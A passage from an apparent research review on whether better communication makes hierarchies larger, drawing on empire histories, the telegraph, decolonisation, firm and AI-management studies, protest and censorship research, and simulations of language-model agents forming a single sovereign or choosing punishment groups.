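The new dates fit the history of communication better, but they leave much of the growth unexplained. Russia nearly tripled in area between 1600 and 1800, when its messengers still rode horses. The British Empire had reached 23 million square kilometres by 1850, two-thirds of its eventual maximum, before any telegraph line connected London to its distant colonies. The largest empire grew tenfold between 1200 and 1300 and then shrank by five-sixths in the next century, while the speed of mounted messengers changed far less. Message speed may limit how large an empire can grow, but it poorly predicts the size of the largest empire at any given time.

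The trend in population differs from the trend in area. Taagepera and Nemčok estimate that the five most populous empires together ruled half of the world's people by AD 1. The five most populous states today have slightly less than half. Large states have far more members than they used to, mainly because the world's population has grown.

Over the full 5,000 years, the trend is still towards larger and fewer states. *More People and Yet Fewer States* (2024) estimates a decline from tens of thousands of separate tribes and states to a few hundred. In *How Top States Have Become Larger* (2024), Taagepera and Nemčok project that a single world state would form around the year 4400 if the trend in the largest state's area continued, or around 5300 if the trend in the most populous state's share of humanity did. Their chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (2024)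 arrives at about 3700 using a count of states that gives more weight to large ones, measured by area. They stress that these are not predictions, and the 1,600-year range in the results supports their caution.

### Disputes over the numbers

Taagepera relied on atlases from the 1970s and earlier, and later researchers have not always checked his figures before reusing them. The historian Sean Manning, in *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (Book and Sword, 2020), objects particularly to Taagepera's listing of the empire of the Medes, in what is now Iran, as the world's largest in 600 BC, with 3 million square kilometres. Since the 1980s most specialists have come to doubt that it existed as an empire, partly because archaeologists have found no monumental buildings, standardised storehouses or royal stamps from it. Manning also added up the areas of the modern countries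 that Persia once ruled and got 6.9 million square kilometres, a quarter more than Taagepera's figure.

Neither correction removes the increase around 600 BC. Leaving out the Medes makes it more abrupt, since the largest empire then grows from 1 million square kilometres under Assyria in 650 BC to at least 5.5 million under Persia in 500 BC. But it also makes explanations of how the increase began depend heavily on a single case.

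Manning suggests that historians could check the distance between an empire's farthest points more easily than its area. Seshat, a databank in which researchers record the features of hundreds of past societies, includes a similar measure called *Largest Communication Distance*, which is the distance from the capital to the farthest provincial capital. This measure would be ideal for testing the growth claim, but the entries are unreliable. The entry for the Golden Horde, a Mongol state that covered about 6 million square kilometres by Taagepera's count, is 300 km. A circle of that area has a radius of nearly 1,400 km. The entry for medieval England is 650 km, but the note beside it gives 650 miles. Several other distances follow modern roads. The coders marked all of these values as "confident".

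### Records before further growth

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) uses Seshat data to examine whether societies need better ways of handling information before they can grow. The data cover 414 observations of 285 societies from 30 regions, from the Neolithic to the eve of industrialisation. Earlier researchers had combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of administration, writing and money. These measures tend to rise together, so a single index of development accounts for 77% of the variation in them.

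Shin and colleagues examined a second index, which accounts for another 6%. It is higher in societies that have more writing, texts and money for their size. On average, the index fell as societies first grew mainly in size, rose as they then mainly improved their records and money, and fell again as they grew in size again. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold.

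The Kansai region of Japan illustrates the second turning point. It was close to the Information Threshold around AD 400. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, Chinese script and a formal law code, and its dominant clan controlled a considerably larger area.

This supports a version of the growth claim in which records matter more than speed. None of the nine measures covers how fast messages travel. A written tax register can help a ruler control distant officials even if it travels no faster than a spoken report.

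The evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Shin and colleagues point out. They drew their main conclusions by inspecting graphs. The sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs, and the most developed societies may look similar because they have reached the top of Seshat's scales. The Inca are also an awkward case. They were the only society from the Americas in the sample to pass the Information Threshold, but they scored very low on the second index because they kept records on knotted cords instead of in writing. The Inca had llamas to carry loads, but Shin and colleagues suspect that a lack of pack animals kept most other societies in the Americas too small to need writing. Transport may therefore have limited growth before information did.

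The order of events is also hard to establish from averages. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) approached this problem by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimating how often cultures on its branches gained or lost certain traits. They define a state as having at least three levels of authority above the local community. The table gives some of the estimated rates, but only their relative sizes matter here.

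| Change | Condition | Rate if present | Rate if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a state | Writing | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Adopting writing | A state | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Adopting writing | Taxation | 0.06 | 0 |
| Becoming a state | Grain as the main crop | 0.07 | 0 |

Writing and states each seem to have made the other more likely. Grain probably came first. It ripens at a predictable time and stores well, which makes it easy to tax, and officials may then have adopted writing to record the taxes. Of the 90 states with data on crops, 14 depended mainly on something other than grain, so a zero in the table doesn't mean there are no exceptions. The results on taxation are the least certain because Opie and Atkinson had tax data for only 83 societies. Societies also borrow from their neighbours, which a family tree can't fully represent.

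### War, farming and horses

The best-known competing explanation is war. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat data to test 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported combination was more productive farming and new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BC.

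Turchin and colleagues had no direct measure of how much societies fought, so they used the variety and sophistication of weapons instead, according to Complexity Science Hub's *blossoms through time*. This makes the result harder to interpret, since a state might have better weapons because it is rich and well organised, whether or not its neighbours threaten it.

Horses make it especially hard to separate the effects of war from those of communication, because a society with good horses can have both cavalry and mounted messengers. The Persian relay system also appeared in the same period as the military changes that Turchin and colleagues emphasise. Some of the effects attributed to cavalry may therefore be due to faster messages, or the reverse.

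These studies are also less independent than they look. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and theoretical work on history, found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolved, and six of them used Seshat. An error in Seshat's coding could therefore affect most of this research.

### Simulated empires

Simulations can test whether a proposed cause would produce empires where they historically arose. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) simulated farming states and nomadic confederations in Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Each region on the map covers about 25,000 square kilometres. A state can annex a neighbouring region if it can send at least 20% more warriors there than the current occupier can.

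Distance limits a state because its warriors need supply officers, who need supplies themselves. The model's key parameter, s, is the number of warriors that one officer can support over 100 km, and Bennett puts it between 1 and 3. As a rough illustration, suppose that every 100 km an army has to leave one person in supply for every s who go on. If s is 1, only 3% of the army can fight 500 km away. If s is 3, about 24% can. A modest improvement in transport could therefore greatly extend a state's reach.

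States in the model also break up. When a state can no longer expand, its warrior class keeps growing until there is too little income to support it, and civil war splits the state in two. Each half has its own capital and can conquer land that was too far from the old capital.

In Bennett's simulation, large farming states appear after 600 BC mainly in response to pressure from mounted nomads on the steppe. Better transport also helps them form, but Bennett takes the dates and places of transport advances from the historical record, so the simulation doesn't explain why those advances happened.

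Two earlier models fit the historical record about equally well with different assumptions, so a good fit is weak evidence that a model's assumptions are right. Turchin and colleagues assumed that war spread habits of large-scale cooperation, and their model reproduced up to 65% of the variation in where large states arose. Bennett's model relied on population growth and civil war and reproduced 60%. Neither model reproduced the sudden growth after 600 BC. Bennett also criticises the Turchin model for having pressure from nomads begin across the whole steppe at once, in 1500 BC, and for generating thousands of tiny states that don't appear in the record.

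### The telegraph in Ceylon

The telegraph is a closer test because it made messages much faster within a few decades, while troops still travelled by ship, by train or on foot. Many historians have believed it strengthened colonial rule. It allowed the government in London to give governors instructions in advance, when previously it could usually only approve or condemn what they had already done.

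Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, tested this belief in Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, which had a telegraph network from 1858. He expected the telegraph to centralise power and weaken the governor's independence. He compared telegrams with letters and memos sent between London and the colony, and between the governor and regional officials. He also looked at three emergencies in which speed should have mattered most: a cholera outbreak in 1877, a riot in 1883 and the collapse of a major bank.

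He concluded that the telegraph did not transform colonial government in Ceylon. Officials added it to their existing system of correspondence, where it was useful but limited. The case shows that a ruler may have a much faster way to communicate and still govern largely by letter. But Ceylon was one small colony that Britain already controlled, so the telegraph may still have mattered in conquering or holding larger territories.

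### The Ottoman and Chinese networks

The Ottoman Empire began building its telegraph network during the Crimean War of the 1850s. Sultan Abdülhamid II later used it to supervise officials in the provinces, but his subjects used it too. When famine struck the eastern provinces in 1879–81, telegrams helped the Armenian Patriarchate in Istanbul raise hundreds of thousands of dollars for Armenians and their neighbours. Kurdish tribes without such connections had to rely on a government deep in debt. In July 1908, rebellious officers and their supporters in Macedonia used the network to demand that the palace restore the constitution, and the sultan gave way within days.

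*Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025) examines whether the telegraph helped the late imperial Chinese state learn about local disasters and provide famine relief. The Qing dynasty built its lines mostly for military purposes, so floods and droughts are less likely to have determined which places got a telegraph. This makes a comparison of places with and without one more informative.

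Fast communication is of little use, however, if officials withhold information. Miao, Noe and Yan (2025), in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, studied reports of natural disasters that Qing officials sent to the emperor. Officials had a duty to report disasters, but a report could embarrass colleagues, who might retaliate. The probability that an official underreported a disaster rose by 2.5% for each additional year until his next reassignment. This underreporting is a form of collusion among subordinates, and faster messages alone don't remove the threat of retaliation that encourages it.

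The telegraph's effect on Chinese markets is better established. *Communication Infrastructure and Stabilizing Food Prices* compared grain prices in places before and after they received a telegraph with prices in places that had none. With the telegraph, extreme prices became rarer and less severe, and local bad weather had less effect on local prices. Prices became more sensitive to bad weather elsewhere on the network, as expected if merchants were sending grain where it was scarce. *Wiring China* also found that the telegraph reduced price rises after floods and droughts, and that it did so more in places with established groups of long-distance traders. In this case faster communication strengthened private networks without orders from the capital.

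The telegraph did not save the Qing dynasty either. In 1800 the dynasty ruled 15 million square kilometres without one. *The Wire* (Thompson, 2015) describes how China built a strategic telegraph network between 1881 and 1899 and combined it with express couriers. Communications still broke down during the Boxer Uprising of 1900. In late 1911 more than a dozen provinces declared independence from the Qing within weeks, and the last emperor abdicated the following February.

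### The end of the overseas empires

The twentieth century is the most important counterexample to the claim that better communication makes hierarchies larger. Telephones, radio and aircraft spread across the world while the largest empires broke up. According to *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, governments in Europe ruled 64% of the Earth's dry land in 1925. They now rule 21%, most of it Siberia. By Taagepera's figures, the three largest states together covered 70 million square kilometres in 1925 and 42 million in 1975. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 193 by 2011, though a few of the later members, such as Japan and Switzerland, were old states.

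The Soviet Union split into 15 states in 1991. In 1978, Taagepera had thought such a break-up somewhat more likely than the creation of new, larger states, although the Soviet Union's growth curve suggested that it would last. Russia is still the largest state by area, but at 17 million square kilometres, it is about the same size as it was in 1800.

Taagepera attributes decolonisation to Europe's loss of its technological lead. Its empires had depended more on the weakness of the people they conquered than on superior organisation, so they could not last once those people acquired modern weapons and methods. The French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954 fits this account. India is harder to explain this way, because Britain left in 1947 without losing a war there.

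Nationalism and mass mobilisation better explain the end of British rule in India. Nationalism changed what people wanted, and mobilisation let them act on it together. About a thousand senior civil servants administered a population of over 300 million, so British rule depended on the cooperation of Indians, much as Hume would have expected. The Indian National Congress used newspapers, railways and mass meetings to organise the withdrawal of that cooperation. On this explanation, better communication helped to break up the empire because it connected Indians with each other as well as London with Delhi.

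Trade explains the timing less well. In the models of Alesina, Spolaore and their colleagues, small states become more viable as foreign trade gets easier. But India and Indonesia became independent in the 1940s, when world trade was smaller relative to output than it had been in 1913. Freer trade may better explain why so many small states have survived since then.

The attitudes of the great powers also mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union both opposed the European empires, for different reasons. In 1956 American financial pressure forced Britain to withdraw from the Suez Canal. In 1960 the United Nations General Assembly voted 89 to none, with nine abstentions, to call for an end to colonialism. Norms against colonialism help explain why stronger neighbours rarely annexed the new states, many of which had small armies.

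These causes reinforced one another, and no study cited here separates their effects. Distance was not decisive, however. Vladivostok is farther from Moscow than Lagos is from London, but Russia kept Vladivostok, where many Russians had settled, while Britain lost Nigeria, where few Britons had. Settlers and their descendants also became the majority in the United States, Canada and Australia, which are still among the world's seven largest states by area.

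Decolonisation therefore refutes the claim that better communication always makes hierarchies larger. It is compatible with the weaker claim that better communication raises their maximum size, because a government today could send orders to officials on every continent within seconds. But once orders can reach everywhere, the size of a state depends on other things, including whether people are willing to obey.

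### International bodies as a higher level

Tegmark might reply that the new states have joined larger hierarchies, such as the European Union. Taagepera's figures can't show this because he counted only sovereign states, and the top level of a power hierarchy doesn't need full sovereignty.

The European Union is a level of authority above the state. Its laws bind 27 states with about 450 million inhabitants, and its court can fine governments that disobey. In 2021 the court ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day in a dispute over the discipline of judges. But the member states keep their own armies and can leave, as Britain did in 2020. The union also has fewer people than India or China, so the added level has not made it the largest political unit by population.

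The United Nations includes almost every state, but it is a much weaker example of a hierarchy. Its Security Council can impose binding sanctions and authorise the use of force, but any of the five permanent members can veto these decisions, and the council relies on member states for troops. It can therefore enforce its decisions against a weak state, but not against the strongest ones. The World Trade Organization has even less power. It can permit a member to retaliate against another's unfair tariffs, but it cannot retaliate itself, so this is closer to community enforcement than to a hierarchy.

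Members can also leave when a body tries to punish them. After a coup in Niger in 2023, the West African bloc ECOWAS closed borders, froze assets and threatened to send troops. It never sent them, and in January 2025 Niger left the bloc together with Mali and Burkina Faso.

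## Evidence from firms and governments in the digital age

Economists can compare thousands of firms that bought different technologies at different times, and regions of one country that got mobile phones or cameras in different years. Historians have only a few dozen large empires to compare. The modern comparisons therefore give better evidence of cause and effect than the history of the telegraph does. However, the studies of governments measure protest, trust and survival, so they provide more evidence about whether a hierarchy is stable than about how large it can grow.

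### Who decides in a factory

Garicano's model predicts that decisions move up a hierarchy when it gets easier to ask a superior, and down when it gets easier to find things out for oneself. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues illustrate this with two jobs in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013; final version 2014). A century ago an ambassador could decide matters of war and peace because asking his government took too long, but today he mostly passes on instructions. Nurses have gained responsibility over the same period because computers help them diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor.

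Bloom and colleagues tested the prediction on about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers, who did not know their answers were being scored. The interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers set their own pace and divided up tasks themselves. Bloom and colleagues then matched the answers to a commercial database of each firm's software and networks.

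| Technology | What it makes easier | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | People reporting to the plant manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide database of orders, stocks, staff and finances | Finding information | Higher | – | – |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Finding information | – | Higher | More |
| Network linking the firm's sites | Sending messages | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | No clear difference |

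The two effects on plant managers are opposite in direction and almost equal in size, at about 0.19 standard deviations each. They are modest for the economy as a whole. If the share of firms with such a database rose from 34% to about 54%, average autonomy would rise by 0.04 standard deviations, about as much as it would if firms employed 38% more college graduates.

Firms choose their own software, so a firm might have bought its database because its plant managers were already independent-minded. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked for differences that firms had not chosen. SAP, the leading supplier of these databases, is based in Walldorf, Germany, and a firm twice as far from Walldorf as another was about 24% less likely to have such a database. Distance predicted who bought SAP's product but not who bought a rival's, which suggests that distance isn't a proxy for something else. For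 networks, they used national differences in the price of leased data lines, which matters more in industries that rely heavily on those lines.

Both methods confirmed the direction of the effects. But Bloom and colleagues concede that the price and distance differences predict adoption less well than they would like. The effects estimated from these differences were also many times larger than in the simple comparison, so the estimates are better evidence of direction than of size.

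This result only partly supports Tegmark's claim that better communication makes hierarchies larger. Better vertical communication gave those at the top more control over decisions, but a firm can centralize decisions without growing. Networks were more common in firms with several plants, which fits the claim, but this may be because those firms have more reason to buy one.

### Software for colleagues

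Programs such as Jira and Smartsheet show team members what everyone is working on and let them divide up the work without asking a manager. This mainly horizontal communication seems to have the opposite effect from a line to headquarters. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* followed 3,017 American public companies from 2010 to 2019. Judging by the skills they asked for in job advertisements, 1,251 of them adopted one of three such programs. The paper compared changes at these firms with changes at similar firms.

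After adoption, managers' share of the workforce fell by about 3%, so a firm of constant size would have gone from 100 managers to 97. Advertisements for other jobs mentioned skills such as teamwork and working independently 5–7% more often. The study counts only middle and senior managers, and firms that buy such software may already intend to give their teams more freedom.

According to the study, technology can reduce the number of managers in two ways. It can help each manager supervise more people, as monitoring software does, or reduce how much supervision staff need. Only the second reliably moves decisions to people lower in the hierarchy. A fall in the number of managers therefore does not prove that a hierarchy is weakening, because the remaining managers may have more control than before.

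### What AI has done to management so far

Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, reconstructed the job hierarchies of more than 3,100 American public companies from online résumés, using people's promotions to infer which jobs rank above others. The average company had ten levels, and hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023. Companies that advertised more jobs requiring AI skills had fewer levels afterwards, but the effect is significant only at the 10% level, partly because few companies changed their number of levels much in that time.

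An earlier study by Tania Babina and colleagues had similar results. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in AI hiring raised the share of entry-level workers by 1.6% and lowered the share of middle managers by 0.8% and of senior managers by 0.7%. Most of the AI in these two studies predates chatbots and AI agents. It sorted data and made predictions, so it resembled the factory database more than the leased line.

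More recent figures are more striking but harder to interpret. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reports data from the payroll company Gusto on 8,500 small businesses, where the number of subordinates per manager rose from a little over three in 2019 to nearly six in 2025. The pandemic occurred during that period, and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so AI can't explain the whole change. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) warns against treating reports of vanishing middle managers as causal evidence about AI. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) still described the flattening as far from mainstream and concentrated in technologically advanced companies.

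A firm with fewer levels does not necessarily have fewer people. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 American firms to records of their staff. Over the first two years after adopting AI, the firms that spent the most on it per employee had about 10% more staff than comparable firms that had not yet adopted it, and 12% more entry-level staff. Firms that spent little showed no significant change. Adopters were already growing faster than other firms, and heavy spenders may have bought AI because they planned to expand. The data also came from Ramp and Revelio Labs, where the researchers worked.

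Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that among American firms that use AI, only 2% had reduced employment because of it, while 66% used it to help people with their tasks. But employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into business functions and invested in it for their operations. So far, the firms that use AI most are flatter and may be larger. This is evidence against the growth claim if "larger" means more levels, but may be evidence for it if "larger" means more members.

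### Whether AI could remove the limit on a firm's size

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish between how good a firm's members are at their tasks and how well they work together. Greater competence raises output at every size but doesn't change which size is best. Coordination does. In their illustrative example, the number of members that maximises output per head is

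1.75/(1 − y) − 1,

where y measures how well the members coordinate.

| Coordination (y) | Best number of members |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the human specialists in the example) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If members became ten times more productive but coordinated no better, the best firm size would still be six. Once y reaches 1, a larger firm always produces more per head, and giant firms made up mostly of AI agents can suddenly displace small ones. Imas and colleagues think AI might bring y to 1 because copies of one model can share everything they know and pursue the same goal. But demand is limited, so as the agents become more competent, fewer of them can supply the whole market and the giant firm shrinks again. The example is not a forecast, and its formula is one convenient choice among many.

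The need for human judgement could still limit how many people a manager can direct. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, assumes that AI can take over routine supervision but not consequential decisions that are hard to reverse. If each subordinate takes 10% of a manager's time, the manager can direct 10 people. If AI takes over everything except decisions that take 2% of the manager's time per subordinate, the maximum is 50, however much the AI improves. A firm with 10,000 workers would then need three levels of managers instead of four. One manager could direct any number of people only if these decisions took no time. Nobody has measured how much time they take in real firms.

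Two other models give reasons not to extrapolate from the first few years. In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), managers have fewer subordinates at first, because AI replaces workers before it replaces the experts who help them. Managers later have more subordinates, as the remaining workers learn to do without help. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that AI also makes it easier to buy services from outsiders. A firm could therefore break up even as its internal coordination improved, as states can when foreign trade gets easier.

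### Phones, social networks and protest

Mobile phones spread across Africa in little more than a decade, often in countries with few landlines. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) examined whether this led to more protest between 1998 and 2012. They divided the continent into about 10,000 squares, each about 55 km across, and compared phone coverage with records of protests. Discontented places might also attract phone companies, so Manacorda and Tesei used lightning as a source of chance variation, because frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of coverage.

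Phones increased protests during downturns but made no difference in ordinary years. When economic growth fell by four percentage points, the number of protests per person rose by 8–23% more in areas with full coverage than in areas with none, depending on the source of the protest data. Manacorda and Tesei attribute this to greater grievance and to people giving up less income when they protest in bad times. Surveys suggest that phones informed people about the economy and made them more responsive to whether others were protesting.

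*Social Media and Protest Participation* (Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova, 2020) separates coordination from information in the protests that followed Russia's disputed parliamentary election of December 2011. The country's main social network, VKontakte (VK), began among students at Saint Petersburg State University, where its founder, Pavel Durov, was studying. Cities that happened to have sent more students there while Durov was enrolled got an early lead in users. The researchers compared these cities with ones that had sent students a few years earlier or later.

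A 10% increase in VK users raised the probability of a protest in a city by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. Yet shortly before the protests, people in cities with more users were, if anything, more supportive of the government, so VK hadn't turned people against it. Protests were also smaller or rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook, although people on either network could read criticism of the government. Both findings suggest that VK mattered because it let people who were already unhappy find one another and agree on a time and place. This is close to what Basu's focal points and the Morris–Shin model of revolts would predict.

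The protests did not bring down the government, and Vladimir Putin won the presidential election the following March. Horizontal communication made collective resistance more likely but did not make it succeed. Messages had a similar effect in the laboratory games against a leader who divides his subjects.

### Censoring coordination instead of criticism

A government can tolerate complaints and still stop people from acting on them together. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could remove them, then checked later which ones were gone. Censors removed about 13% of the posts. They were no more likely to remove harsh criticism of leaders and policies than praise. They were much more likely to remove posts about events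 that could bring people onto the streets, even if the posts supported the government.

The same researchers confirmed this with an experiment in 2014. They submitted their own posts to 100 Chinese sites, randomly varying whether each post concerned collective action and whether it supported the government. Censors were more likely to block posts about collective action, and support for the government made no difference. Allowing criticism also eases the dictator's dilemma, since the central government can learn from complaints about local officials what is going wrong in the provinces.

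Censorship can work without blocking everything, because most people make little effort to get around it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and few of the others read foreign news. When the researchers temporarily encouraged some students to read it, those students kept reading, and their beliefs and political attitudes changed substantially. Little of what they learned reached their friends. Egorov and Sonin take the experiment as evidence that access is not enough unless people have a reason to look.

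People can limit propaganda by ignoring it. In a model that Egorov and Sonin use, citizens want to keep a strong ruler and remove a weak one, and they gain 1 from choosing correctly. Suppose the chance that the ruler is strong is 40%. If his media always call him strong when he is, and do so two-thirds of the time when he is weak, citizens have just enough reason to believe them, and he stays in power 80% of the time. But if following the news takes effort worth 0.1, people will follow it only if the media call a weak ruler strong at most half the time, which lowers his chance of staying in power to 70%. Consistent with this, researchers found that state propaganda in Venezuela and East Germany was less effective where viewers could watch other channels.

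### Surveillance and the people who run it

In *AI-tocracy*, the best-known study of AI surveillance, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest in China with nearly three million government contracts. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

The study used the weather to test whether the technology worked, since weather affects how likely people are to protest. The same favourable weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This is fairly good evidence that surveillance reduces protest, because local officials can't choose the weather. However, the measure of unrest comes from news reports, so it would also fall if officials with more cameras got better at keeping protests out of the news. The companies that won the contracts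 then developed more new software, including for private customers, so the state's demand for control also improved the technology.

Xu Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, studied China's digital surveillance programme, the Golden Shield Project, and found that local governments that had it spent more on the police, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. A ruler who can't tell supporters from opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, but surveillance lets him arrest his opponents and spend less on everybody else. Surveillance can therefore make a hierarchy more stable while those at the bottom get less from Tegmark's bargain, in which people obey in return for benefits.

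Someone still has to interpret the information and act on it. Egorov and Sonin note that a ruler who relies on secret services instead of a free press in effect shares power with them. He also has to choose between capable subordinates and loyal ones. In their model, a lieutenant judges whether a challenge to the ruler is strong or weak. He always recognises a strong challenge, but he recognises a weak one only with probability λ, which measures his competence. If he believes the challenge is strong, he may take a bribe to change sides. If he does and the challenge turns out to be weak, the ruler punishes him.

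If half of all challenges are weak and the punishment is a loss of 100, a lieutenant with λ of 0.9 will betray the ruler for any bribe above 10, while one with λ of 0.2 will require more than 80. The competent lieutenant is more dangerous because he can be surer that he is joining the winning side. A ruler who fears a coup may therefore prefer people who misread the reports they get, and better surveillance is of limited use to such people. This would change if AI could replace them, a possibility discussed later.

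Some evidence suggests that rulers do make this choice. According to Egorov and Sonin, a study of 12,000 appointments in the Chinese army found that loyal officers did better when the leadership worried about threats at home, and officers with combat experience did better when it worried about threats from abroad. Rulers also vary in how much good information they need. Dictatorships with more oil have less press freedom, while democracies show no such pattern, probably because badly informed officials do less harm to a ruler who lives on oil revenue.

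### Who controls the channel

In these studies, the effect of communication on hierarchy seems to depend on who controls the channel and whom it connects. The largest direct test is *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2021). It used surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017 to compare changes in opinion across regions as fast mobile internet arrived.

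Going from no mobile internet coverage to full coverage lowered confidence in the national government by about 6 percentage points on average. Confidence fell only where the internet was uncensored, even though countries that censored it had the same phones and masts. The fall was larger where the government censored newspapers and television but left the internet uncensored. Part of the effect came from news of real corruption, so the internet should lower confidence less where the government is less corrupt.

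Germany in the 1930s is an even closer comparison, because control of radio changed hands within weeks. Maja Adena and colleagues (2015) found that radio reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and early 1933, when its political news was hostile to the party. After the Nazis took over the stations, about a month of propaganda undid that effect. Later broadcasts encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities, though Egorov and Sonin add that the broadcasts backfired in areas where attitudes towards Jews had been favourable.

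Governments that can't control a channel sometimes switch it off. The advocacy group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Their effect is hard to measure because governments impose them when they already expect trouble, but there is little evidence that they reliably prevent protest. Navid Hassanpour (2014) found that when Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, protests in Cairo spread to more parts of the city. People who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves. Jan Rydzak (2019) found that shutdowns in Indian states tended to precede more violent protest, perhaps because peaceful protest needs more organisation. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, and the prime minister resigned five days later after mass protests over the ban and corruption.

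A shutdown also keeps the government from monitoring its opponents online. In *Repression Technology*, Anita Gohdes (2020) examined more than 60,000 killings by the Syrian government during the civil war. Where people had better internet access, a larger share of the killings targeted particular individuals rather than being indiscriminate. This correlation may partly reflect the government's firmer control of some areas than others, but it suggests that a regime able to monitor a network may prefer to leave it on.

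Control of a channel can also change after people come to depend on it. By Durov's account, the Russian security service asked him in 2013 for data on Ukrainian protest groups that used VK. He refused, and lost control of the company the following year. In 2021, businesses linked to the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took it over. Since September 2025, Russia has required new phones to come with Max, a messaging app that VK developed.

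## Simulations with AI agents

Researchers can restart a society of AI agents from the same point and change one rule at a time, which nobody can do with a state or a firm. In most of these simulations, each agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The researchers describe the agent's situation in a prompt, and the model outputs an action. These experiments are quick to run, but the wording of the prompt can steer the agents towards a particular outcome.

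### A single sovereign

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such agents would follow Hobbes's path from conflict to a single ruler. Nine agents, all running on GPT-3.5, each began with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and ate 1 unit of food a day. An agent could farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim could concede or resist, and resistance was more likely to succeed if the victim was the stronger of the two. A victim that conceded became the robber's subordinate. The robber could then take whatever it liked from the subordinate and was supposed to protect it from others.

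In all four baseline runs, everyone ended up under one agent, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before a sovereign emerged to 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%.

The rules made this outcome very likely. Submission was permanent, and a superior who conceded to someone else brought all his subordinates along. The number of independent agents could therefore fall but never rise, and eight concessions by independent agents were enough to leave a single sovereign. The simulation could show how fast power would concentrate, but it couldn't test whether the hierarchy was stable, because nobody could rebel. The speed varied, with agents that remembered only one day taking more than 90 days on average to reach a single sovereign, and some groups never did.

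The prompts also encouraged this outcome by describing the agents as self-centred, ranking glory above self-preservation, and explaining that resistance stops being the correct choice after many defeats by the same robber. Hunger can't explain the early robberies, since a day of farming 10 units of land yielded 5 units of food on average, five times what an agent ate in a day.

### Joining a group that can punish

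In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds without exchanging messages. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could punish or reward each other and a group without these powers.

| Players | Tokens contributed, out of 20 | Chose the group with punishment | Punishments per reward |
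|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The figures for these four models are averages of five runs. The standard deviation of earnings per round across runs was 1.2 tokens for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama.

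Llama and GPT-4o agents almost always joined the group that allowed punishment but hardly punished anyone. They mostly gave rewards, which only moved tokens from one member to another. Their cooperation didn't depend on deterrence. The o1-mini agents, which work through a problem step by step before answering, contributed a quarter of their tokens or less in 69% of decisions. These models are now old, so current ones may not show the same contrast between the two types.

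Punishment by peers may not work on language-model agents. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, at every model size tested. The agents punished the wrong targets, and being punished in one round barely affected whom they punished in the next.

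### Managers and elected leaders

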